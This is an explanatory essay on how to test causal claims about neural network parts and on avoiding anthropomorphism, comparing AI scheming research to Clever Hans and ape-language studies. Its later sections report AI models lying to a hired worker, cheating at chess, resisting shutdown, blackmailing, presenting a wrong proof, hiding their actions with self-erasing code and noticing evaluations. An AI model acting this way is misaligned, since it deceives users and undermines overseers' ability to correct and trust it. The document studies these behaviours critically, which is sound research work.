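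Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, reply that experimenters don't need to intervene on the whole. They intervene on its starting conditions, such as the touch, and then measure the neuron and the worm's movement. On this view, a part belongs to the mechanism if it lies causally between the input and the output. Four findings together are enough to show this:

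- Blocking the part's activity changes or prevents the usual output.
- Stimulating the part produces the output.
- When the input produces the output, it also activates the part.
- The activity in the blocking and stimulation experiments matches the activity that the input normally produces, in kind and in range.

The matching condition matters especially for steering. Suppose a worm backs away when touched, and the touch makes one of its neurons fire in rhythmic bursts. An experimenter then makes the worm back away by forcing that neuron to fire steadily 80 times a second. The experiment does not show that the bursts cause the normal response. Someone who steers a network should likewise check that the added activity stays within the range recorded during the natural behaviour.

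Some genuine parts fail the test. Removing one kidney may have no measurable effect, because the other takes over. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the axle of the pedals and is essential, but nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating the bracket, and pedalling does not change it. The test would also miss a unit whose activity is constant, even if other units rely on it. Craver and colleagues therefore present their conditions as sufficient but not necessary.

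Baumgartner and Casini (2025) argue in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that this reply concedes too much, because it turns the relation between a whole and its parts into ordinary causation and offers no way to show that something is *not* a part. The first objection matters little for research on agents, where people usually want a causal account of the steps from observation to action. The second is more serious. Removing either the bracket or a power supply stops the behaviour, and neither responds to the input, so the test cannot show that one is part of the mechanism and the other is not.

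### How necessity and sufficiency come apart

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on network internals, calls a part *necessary* if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and *sufficient* if the behaviour occurs when only that part is active. It recommends testing sufficiency by patching, but patching leaves the rest of the network running, so it is a weaker test than the definition requires. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a model of protein sequences, came closer to the definition by setting everything except the proposed circuit to zero and checking whether the circuit still produced the behaviour.

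Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that patching and removal can disagree even in a very simple system. Suppose an agent turns left if a score $s$ is above zero and right if it is below, and three units contribute to the score:

$$s = 0.5 + a_1 + a_2 + a_3$$

Each unit's activity is 1 when food is on the left and −0.5 when it is on the right. The intact agent's score is therefore 3.5 with food on the left and −1 with food on the right. The table shows the effect of patching units from the opposite situation or setting them to zero.

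| Change | Score with food on the right | Score with food on the left |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 (turns right) | 3.5 (turns left) |
| Patch any one unit | 0.5 (turns left) | 2 (turns left) |
| Patch all three | 3.5 (turns left) | −1 (turns right) |
| Remove any one unit | −0.5 (turns right) | 2.5 (turns left) |
| Remove all three | 0.5 (turns left) | 0.5 (turns left) |

With food on the right, patching any one unit reverses the agent's decision, but removing any one does not. Each unit is sufficient to change the decision, and none is necessary for it. In general, if unit $i$ has weight $w_i$, the two procedures change the score by

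$$\text{patch: } w_i\big(a_i^{\text{other}} - a_i^{\text{current}}\big), \qquad \text{removal: } -w_i\,a_i^{\text{current}}$$

In the example, these are 1.5 and 0.5. A patch measures how much the unit's activity differs between the two situations, and a removal measures its level in the current one, so neither number limits the other.

Khemais attributes the disagreement to redundancy, which is only part of the explanation. An agent with one unit and the formula $s = -0.5 + a_1$ would also score −1 with food on the right, 0.5 after a patch and −0.5 after a removal. The disagreement arises here because removal, which sets the unit's activity to zero, changes it less than the patch does. Redundancy matters when the food is on the left, because removing the only unit would then make the agent turn the wrong way, whereas removing one of three would not.

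The table also shows the danger of testing in only one situation. With all three units removed, the agent turns left wherever the food is. An experimenter who tested it only with food on the left would see no change and could wrongly conclude that the units don't matter.

Khemais looked for the same disagreement in small transformers trained to look up a value in a list of three pairs. A marker indicated whether the query was the key itself or a coded substitute. In one network, patching the output of the first feed-forward layer reversed the tested preference in 85% of cases. Removing the corresponding directions from the layer's weights left 57% of answers correct, so the layer was not strictly necessary but clearly contributed. Of all the answers, 99.3% were either correct or what the network would give if it treated the code as the key itself. The removal had evidently damaged the decoding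 and left the lookup intact.

The theorem assumes that parts contribute independently, but removing an attention head also changes the input to later layers. Khemais tested 39 sets of removals in five networks and found that the theory's predictions got worse as such interactions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83. A cut-off that separated good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 sets failed to do so in the full collection.

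Interactions also limit what separate patches can show in larger models. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) compared patching two places separately with patching them together in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. In 171 of 185 runs, the predicted interaction was over ten times more visible when the researchers patched both places at once. Anyone who adds up the effects of separate patches is therefore assuming that the effects don't interact, which those patches generally cannot test.

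*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) concludes that patching identifies one way to control the output, but doesn't show that it is the only way or that the network needs it. The paper endorses patching both to restore a behaviour and to disrupt it. In the three-unit agent, this would show that one patch is enough to turn it left but turning it right takes all three. The paper also points out that a claim of necessity has to specify what stays fixed when the part is removed. In an artificial network, the experimenter can let later parts respond to the loss or hold them at their original activity, and can run the same input both ways.

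### Which computation the part performs

An agent's turn can depend on a unit without revealing what the unit computes. To test a more specific claim, researchers write down a simple model of the supposed computation and specify which internal activity stands for each of its variables. Changing a variable in the model should then have the same result as changing the corresponding activity in the network. This is the idea of *causal abstraction*, which one can write as

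$$\tau\big(\text{network}(x, \omega(i))\big) \approx \text{model}(x, i)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $i$ is a change to a variable in the model, $\omega$ translates $i$ into a change to the network, and $\tau$ translates the network's resulting state back into the model's terms.

Suppose an experimenter thinks that an agent foraging in a corridor chooses its direction by subtracting its own position from the remembered position of food. When the agent is at cell 3 and remembers food at cell 10, the difference is +7 and it goes right. If she replaces the memory with one of food at cell 1, the difference should become −2 and the agent should go 2 cells left. If she instead changes the agent's internal estimate of its own position to 12, the difference should again be −2. A lesion would be a weaker test, because she could predict only that the agent would get lost, which is consistent with many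 other explanations.

Even when many predictions are correct, a different computation could produce the same results in the situations tested. A useful further test is to replace the part with the proposed rule, as researchers did with the forager's command neuron.

### How many tests are enough

A match between a model and a network in 95% of tests could be luck, especially if the experimenter kept checking the results and stopped when they looked good. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes a way to attach statistical guarantees to such results. The experimenter first specifies which inputs and which interventions the claim covers, then samples from them and gives each test a score from 0 to 1. If the number of tests $n$ was fixed in advance, the true average lies within

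$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the measured one with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, this is 4.3 percentage points.

The guarantee does not apply if the experimenter keeps checking the results and uses them to decide when to stop. Asiaee therefore uses *confidence sequences*, which remain valid at all steps simultaneously. The simplest version spreads the permitted error over all possible stopping points by replacing $\delta$ with $6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$, which widens the margin after 1,000 tests to 9.5 points. A more efficient version accounts for how much the scores vary, and needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

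In one experiment, Asiaee patched sets of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small and measured how much of the model's normal behaviour they restored when it had to complete a sentence with the right name. The efficient method needed 102 tests to certify that the set of 13 heads restored at least 90% of that behaviour on average, compared with 1,875 for the simple method.

However, the certificate did not identify the mechanism. All the sets, including the one with only three heads, restored between 95.9% and 97.2% and so qualified for a certificate of at least 95%. The score also caps results at 100%, which would hide overshooting of the kind Khemais observed.

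Another experiment showed why a claim must state which interventions were used. Asiaee reduced a layer in a network that recognises handwritten digits from 512 units to 256, then swapped activity between runs in both the original and the reduced version. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best reduced version agreed with the original in 99.0% of tests. With a 50% chance, agreement fell to 68.9%. Reporting only the first figure would greatly overstate how similar the two networks were.

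Asiaee acknowledges that the method addresses estimation but not identification. It can reliably measure an effect, but whether that effect supports the proposed causal explanation depends on further assumptions.

### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined whether researchers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. For example, someone who uses patching to identify a circuit may assume that the circuit includes every relevant route, that the patch does not activate normally dormant routes, and that the chosen score captures the behaviour of interest.

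One coder assessed ten papers on circuits, learned features, causal abstraction and decoding. None had a section on its identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Three partly examined how violations would affect their conclusions, but none tested whether an assumption was false. Five treated a measure of success, such as how well a circuit reproduced the model's output, as establishing the causal claim, and three others partly did so.

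Two coders then assessed 30 papers. They again found no dedicated section on assumptions, and they judged that 19 or 26 papers used a measure of success in place of an argument, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. This larger audit is weaker evidence than it appears, because the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and year, so they could hardly tell whether a paper had a particular section. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

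Lin and Liu audited the main text of ten papers, so their counts are more informative, but they chose the papers deliberately and do not claim that they represent the field. A missing section does not make a paper's conclusion wrong. The stronger argument for disclosure is that readers need to know what would undermine a causal claim.

Lin and Liu propose that authors say whether their claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test or challenge them, and explain what would follow if they were false. They accept that this could become a formality, and ask reviewers to distinguish real tests from standard phrases. For a claim that the ForageWorld agents use their position signal, one useful assumption to list would be that erasing the signal removes information about position and nothing else, because an experimenter could check it.

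### Why selected function needs experiments on training

None of these experiments on a finished network can show which effect training favoured. Two networks with identical weights will respond identically to every lesion and patch, even if they acquired those weights in different ways. Their parts have the same causal roles but may have different selected functions. Craver and colleagues draw a related distinction between explaining a system by its components and explaining it by the causes that produced it.

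Suppose a unit makes a forager rest at night, which both saves energy and keeps the forager away from predators. Lesions could establish that the unit has both effects. To find out which one training favoured, researchers would have to train some new agents where resting saves energy but there are no predators, and others where there are predators but resting saves no energy. If the unit's counterpart regularly developed only when there were predators, that would be good evidence that avoiding them was the effect training favoured.

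Some of the studies described earlier included experiments of this kind. Linear decoders found no position signal in ForageWorld agents trained without the position objective, so the signal probably developed because that objective required it, whether or not it also helps the agents find food. Likewise, evolution produced no single command neuron when the food zone was in the middle of the arena, so the neuron's appearance depended on more than the general advantage of switching between searching and grazing.

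Other claims still need such a test. In ForageWorld, the agent's behaviour changed suddenly when pruning began, and lesions in the finished agent cannot separate the effects of pruning from those of practice. Researchers could start pruning at a different point in training, or omit it, and see whether the change in behaviour moves or disappears.

Saved copies from different stages of training can show when a part appeared and when it began to improve the score. But this timing is weak evidence of why the part developed, because many things change together during training. A more direct experiment would prevent the part from producing the proposed effect throughout training while leaving its other effects intact. If the part still developed in several separately trained agents, the proposed effect would not have been needed to produce it. If it failed to develop, the researchers would still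 have to check that the restriction had not made learning harder in general. They could do this by blocking an unrelated effect of similar size in a control group.

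## Anthropomorphic interpretation and how to guard against it

Suppose a simulated forager backs away whenever a predator comes close, and one of its units becomes active each time. An experimenter who calls this the "fear unit" has borrowed from human psychology at three separate steps:

- *Choosing the test.* She used a predator because frightened people and animals retreat. An agent that responded to danger in another way, such as by eating faster, would seem to have no response at all.
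- *Naming the behaviour.* "Fleeing" implies that the agent retreats because of the danger, but it may retreat from anything that moves, including harmless cows.
- *Naming the internal part.* Even if the agent does flee from danger, the unit may only track how fast the predator is moving.

The experimenter may credit the agent with a capacity it lacks (*over-attribution*) or miss one it has (*under-attribution*). Animal psychologists have made both mistakes.

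### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s, a retired Berlin schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse, Hans, that answered questions by tapping its hoof. Hans could apparently add, read a calendar and tell the time. A commission examined the horse in 1904 and found no trickery. Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which seemed to rule out secret signals.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew. The questioner held up a numbered card, sometimes without having looked at it. Hans was usually right when the questioner knew the number and usually wrong otherwise. Hans also failed when blinkers hid the questioner from view. Pfungst noticed that people leaned forward slightly after asking a question, to watch the hoof, and raised their heads slightly when the taps reached the right number. The first movement started the tapping and the second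 stopped it, and Pfungst could produce both effects by making the movements on purpose.

The commission had looked for deliberate signals, but there were none. Pfungst succeeded by removing the proposed cue and then producing it without asking a question. Hans was impressively good at reading small movements, but he wasn't doing arithmetic.

A prompt can cue a language model in much the same way, as the instruction about keys may have done in Arghal and colleagues' grid world.

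### Morgan's canon and its critics

A decade before the Hans affair, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule against such mistakes. Under *Morgan's canon* (1894), researchers should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. Morgan had watched his terrier learn to open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. The dog put its head through the railings in many places until it happened to lift the latch, and over time it became quicker at this. A visitor who had not seen the dog learn might have thought that it understood latches.

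One difficulty with Morgan's canon is deciding which faculties are lower. Suppose one agent navigates mazes with 10,000 memorised turns, and another with a small internal map. Memorised habits seem more primitive, but the map is the more compact explanation. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that a preference for lower faculties needs its own justification, because a lack of evidence for a higher faculty is not evidence against it. The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick would drop the canon and accept whichever explanation the evidence supports best.

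The primatologist Frans de Waal objected that if two closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest account of their evolution may be that they share a mental process, even a sophisticated one. This argument doesn't extend to artificial agents, which share no ancestry with us. Language models learn from human writing, which is a reason to expect human-like text from them, but they could produce it through different processes from ours.

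Morgan later added that his canon allows an explanation that appeals to a higher mental faculty when there is independent evidence that the animal has that faculty. With that addition, the canon is reasonable advice to rule out simpler explanations before accepting a more ambitious one, but it is a poor reason to conclude that the simplest one is true.

### Overlooking an ability

De Waal used the word *anthropodenial* for the refusal to recognise human-like traits in animals. In one of his examples, elephants had failed to use sticks to reach food. An elephant smells and feels with its trunk, so picking up a stick interferes with the organ it needs to find the food. When researchers gave a young elephant named Kandula a sturdy box, he pushed it under some fruit and stood on it. The stick test had relied on the assumption that a trunk works like a hand. Similar faults in tests led researchers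 to underestimate dogs' object permanence and language models' arithmetic.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner adds that researchers often compare animals and machines with an inflated picture of human performance, a bias he calls *anthropofabulation*. For example, critics say a network needs thousands of images to learn what a child learns from a few examples. Counting each object as one example greatly understates the child's experience, because the child sees it from many angles over a long time. The chicks in Wood's laboratory likewise saw only one object but could watch it for five days.

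Voudouris and colleagues describe a possible case of over-attribution in image recognition. Networks can identify objects as accurately as people, but changes too small for a person to notice can make the networks fail, apparently because they rely on superficial patterns such as texture. Buckner's argument is a reason to check the human side of this comparison too. In 2019, Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone showed people images designed to fool networks, many of which looked like nonsense. People could often pick the label that a network had given, so human and network perception may differ less than the failures suggest.

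Researchers should measure human performance under the same conditions as agents' instead of assuming it, though doing so does not imply that networks are equal to people. For example, an experimenter who assumed that children nearly always pass the cup task with a visible ball would have exaggerated the gap between children and the agents.

### Ape language and AI scheming

*Scheming* means pursuing misaligned goals covertly and strategically. Researchers have tested language models for scheming, for example by giving them opportunities to deceive users or avoid being shut down. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this research repeats the mistakes researchers made in the 1960s and 1970s when they tried to teach language to apes.

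Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee named Washoe almost like a human child and taught her 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and the phrase became famous as evidence that she could combine words into new meanings. But she may have made one sign for the water and another for the bird. Without a record of all her combinations, including the meaningless ones, nobody could tell how often an apt pair would occur by chance.

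The psychologist Herbert Terrace began with similar hopes for a chimpanzee named Nim, but recorded every exchange between Nim and his trainers. The videos showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Nim's "sentence" of 16 signs consisted of repeated requests for an orange. Terrace proposed that Nim had learned only that making many signs brought food or tickling sooner. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published these results in 1979.

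Summerfield and colleagues' example from AI research is a well-known story about GPT-4. OpenAI reported that the model had tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out computer programs), and had pretended to be blind. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model. OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the full transcript, so outsiders can't tell how much the researcher encouraged the lie.

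Summerfield and colleagues also criticise vague definitions. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games. Summerfield and colleagues accept that this was cheating. But the study's definition of a "hack" could also include ordinary blunders, because it covered unexpected moves on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent.

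The most useful suggestion for guarding against anthropomorphic interpretation is to change the story in a test while keeping the conflict between instructions. When a model is told to finish a task at all costs and then told to shut down, it sometimes continues, and researchers describe this as resisting shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert, and then told that another is better, might also sometimes stick with the first instruction. If it did, continuing in the shutdown test would be weak evidence of a drive to survive.

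They make four recommendations:

- Report how often a behaviour occurs, as well as striking examples.
- Include control conditions that test a plausible "null" explanation, such as that the model is following instructions.
- State in advance what would count as scheming and what might cause it.
- Avoid mental terms that the experiment doesn't support. "Deception", for instance, requires evidence that the model represented the truth while giving false information.

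The comparison with ape research has limits. Summerfield and colleagues concede that AI systems are improving quickly, whereas chimpanzees were not. AI experiments are also far easier to repeat, so later researchers can test an anecdote thousands of times. Some studies, such as Vaid's on cheating, already use control conditions and report how often the behaviour occurs.

Some of the criticism is now out of date. Summerfield and colleagues objected to a paper claiming that language models "often know when they are being evaluated", because the models in it had only classified transcripts of other conversations. They compared this to saying that a network knows whether its own computer is indoors because it can tell photographs of rooms from photographs of fields. Since then, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning during its own tests has referred to being evaluated, which is much more direct evidence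 for the claim.

### When one failure is enough

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who worked on several of the criticised studies, welcomed the call for more rigour and agreed that anecdotes are easy to over-interpret. But he argued that the need for controls depends on the purpose of the experiment.

| Purpose | Question | Need for controls |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | How likely is the model to misbehave in practice? | Essential, because instructions can produce almost any tendency |
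| Capability | Could the model carry out a sophisticated harmful plan if it tried? | Important but not always critical, because some behaviour is too complex to occur by chance |
| Red-teaming (deliberately searching for failures) | Does the model ever break a rule that it should always follow? | Less important, because one genuine case refutes "always" |

This distinction is sound, and it explains why an artificial scenario can still be useful. If a developer claims that a model never blackmails anyone, one case of blackmail in a contrived office scenario refutes the claim. However, one case is little evidence of how often the model would do this. One failure in 1,000 independent runs gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.003% to 0.56% for the true rate, and that range applies only to situations like those in the test. The failure must also be genuine, so a case of "cheating" that was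 only an unexpected chess move would not refute a claim that a model never cheats.

Hubinger rejected the advice to avoid mental terms because he thought following it would make papers much harder for lay readers to understand, with essentially no scientific benefit. Summerfield and colleagues had compared a model to an actor playing a gangster, in that we can't infer the actor's own beliefs and desires from the role. Hubinger accepted the comparison but argued that if a model plays a character that has beliefs and desires, mental terms are appropriate for describing that character, and that people usually deal with the assistant character. Other alignment researchers go further and point out that it is hard even to define strategic deception without referring to what the deceiver believes.

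Both sides can therefore accept "the assistant deceived the user" if there is evidence about what the model represented as true. They still disagree about how widely such a description applies. Experimenters can test this by changing the role and the story and seeing whether the behaviour persists. The game experiments by Wang, Lester and Srivastava suggest that one scenario is a weak basis for describing a stable character.

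### Whether "desperate" names an emotion

The same problem arises in interpreting a model's internal parts, such as the emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Adding the "desperate" vector made the model more likely to cheat and to attempt blackmail, as a desperate person might. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model has "functional emotions", which are patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on human emotions and driven by internal representations of emotion concepts. They do not claim that the model feels anything, or that its emotions work as human ones do.

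The researchers also defend some anthropomorphic reasoning. A language model learns from human writing and then learns to play an assistant, so it may draw on what it has learned about human reactions when the developer's instructions don't cover a situation. They argue that someone who refuses to use psychological terms may overlook important behaviour. The word "desperate" helped them choose which vector to test and guess what it might do. But Anthropic's summary goes too far in calling such reasoning "essential", because the steering experiment would have produced the same result if the researchers had called the pattern "vector 43".

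In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust compares this use of "emotion" with a laptop's "memory". We can say a laptop remembers a picture without implying that it experiences anything, because "memory" also has a purely functional meaning. Rust thinks another word would prevent confusion, but finds it hard to suggest one. *When Emotion Descriptors Fail* calls for new names designed for AI. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, are stricter. They would describe what people build a system to do and what they use it for, assign agency only to the people, and avoid flattering comparisons with thought.

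The laptop comparison leaves out that engineers can specify exactly what computer memory has to do, whereas researchers disagree about what human emotions do. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors, unlike emotional states as we usually think of them, mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that moment. The "desperate" vector became active when the model read a desperate email from the executive, and again when the model, as the assistant, decided to blackmail him. Activity along the vector therefore doesn't show by itself whose desperation the model is representing. The phrase "emotion concept", which Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs* uses throughout, fits these results better than "emotion".

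#### A rival explanation

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes that the vectors may represent features of the model's situation, such as how many options remain or whether someone is watching, rather than emotions. Because people describe such situations in emotional language, a vector derived from stories about desperate characters will partly match the model's representation of "an agent running out of options". Steering with that vector could then change behaviour even if no emotion were involved.

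Peiris applies this idea to Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. While the model attempted an impossible proof, activity along the "desperate" vector rose, then fell when the model settled on a trivial shortcut. It rose again briefly when the model doubted the shortcut, before the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors became dominant as the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds satisfaction with a wrong answer hard to explain as an emotion. But people are often satisfied with wrong answers they believe are right, so this episode fits both explanations.

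A better test would use episodes in which the model hid what it had done, for example by writing code that erased itself. Anthropic analysed these with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks activity down into many patterns, only a few of which are active at once. Patterns the researchers had labelled "concealment" and "avoiding suspicion" were active, but the report includes no emotion readings for these episodes. Peiris predicts that the emotion vectors will be flat or neutral during the concealment if the situational explanation is right.

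Flat readings would show that monitoring emotion vectors can miss dangerous behaviour. They would not settle what the "desperate" vector represents in other episodes, because concealment might be unemotional even if cheating under pressure is not. Almost any result could also fit the rival explanation under some description of the situation. "Concealment" is a human word too, so it needs the same checks as "desperate".

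### Whether networks are model organisms

The term *model organism* is disputed when applied to whole networks. Biologists use it for species such as the mouse and the fruit fly, which they study partly to learn about other species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) notes that definitions differ, even on which species qualify.

The Transmitter's *Reserve the term ‘model organism’ for biological systems* (2026) opposes extending the term to artificial networks. It traces a shift in neuroscience from treating networks as computational models to ranking them alongside mice, flies and monkeys. In 2024, for instance, one group proposed that vision networks are "different model organisms". The label can also have practical consequences. Ankeny and Leonelli observe that competition for grants has pushed biologists to work on recognised model organisms, or to justify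 calling their own species one.

Mariya Toneva disagrees in The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*. A traditional computational model contains the mechanisms its designers want to test. A language model is like a mouse because neuroscientists did not design its mechanisms and have to discover them by experiment.

Toneva's own research also illustrates the risk. Language models trained only on text could predict activity in the auditory cortex, a brain region that processes sound, even though the models did not process sound themselves. Longer written words tend to have more speech sounds, so a model that represents word length can predict some of the brain's response to speech. When Toneva's group disrupted the information about word length, the models could no longer predict activity in this region.

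Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected a simulation based on a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained a network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, although the combination is biologically meaningless. The realistic walking was therefore no evidence that the "brain" worked like a fly's.

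AI safety researchers use "model organism" in another sense, often for a model they have deliberately trained to misbehave. *On Model Organisms* distinguishes between disabling a gene in an animal to learn what the gene normally does and disabling it to study the resulting disease. A mouse with an artificially induced cancer can be a poor guide to human cancers, which vary between patients and often develop in old age. Likewise, a model trained to deceive may differ from one that begins to deceive through ordinary training.

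Toneva is right that researchers can study a network much as they study an organism. But the term "model organism" also implies that results will carry over to another system, and this needs evidence. Common descent gives some initial reason to expect it for a mouse, but for a network researchers have to establish it for each mechanism, as Toneva's group did when it tested the match with the auditory cortex. "Experimental subject" describes the network's role without implying that results will carry over.

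### Safeguards

**Fixing an operational definition in advance** prevents researchers from widening a term after seeing the results, and makes an overly broad definition easier to spot. A chess study could define cheating as changing the position by anything other than a legal move, which would exclude blunders. If the term describes an internal part of the agent, the definition should specify which situations activate that part and what should happen when experimenters add or remove its activity.

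Researchers can guard against anthropomorphic interpretation by looking for a simpler explanation of the same behaviour. Clever Hans and Nim both seemed more capable than they were until someone proposed another way they could have got the same reward. The simpler explanation has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. "The model represents its situation" is too vague, but "the vector tracks how many options remain" can be tested. To avoid underestimating an agent, researchers should also consider mundane explanations of failure, such as an elephant being tested with an unsuitable instrument.

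**Blind scoring.** Scorers should not know which agent or condition produced a response, or which result the researchers expect. The people who interpreted the chimpanzee Washoe's signs had also raised her. Blinding the scorers would not have exposed the horse Clever Hans, because anyone could count his taps correctly; the questioner also had to be unaware of the answer. With language models, a second person can check the prompts for hints before the experiment. An AI judge needs checking too, since Roll and colleagues found that changing the judge changed which symptoms distinguished two types of lesion.

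**A new prediction that separates the label from its rival.** The strength of the evidence depends on how much more probable the result is under one explanation than under the other:

$$\frac{P(\text{label} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{rival} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{label})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{rival})} \times \frac{P(\text{label})}{P(\text{rival})}$$

Observing a result that is 90% likely under both the anthropomorphic explanation and its rival doesn't change their relative odds. If the result is 80% likely under the anthropomorphic explanation and 20% likely under the rival, observing it multiplies the odds in favour of the anthropomorphic explanation by four.

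To test whether the vector represents "desperation" or "few options remain", researchers could give a model the same impossible programming task in two versions, one where failure is harmless and one where it delays a patient's treatment. The number of options would be the same in both, so activity along the vector should be similar if it represents "few options remain" and higher in the second version if it represents "desperation". Researchers could then keep the consequences constant and remove options one at a time. If activity followed only the number of options, "desperate" would be the wrong name for the vector, even though adding it makes the model cheat.
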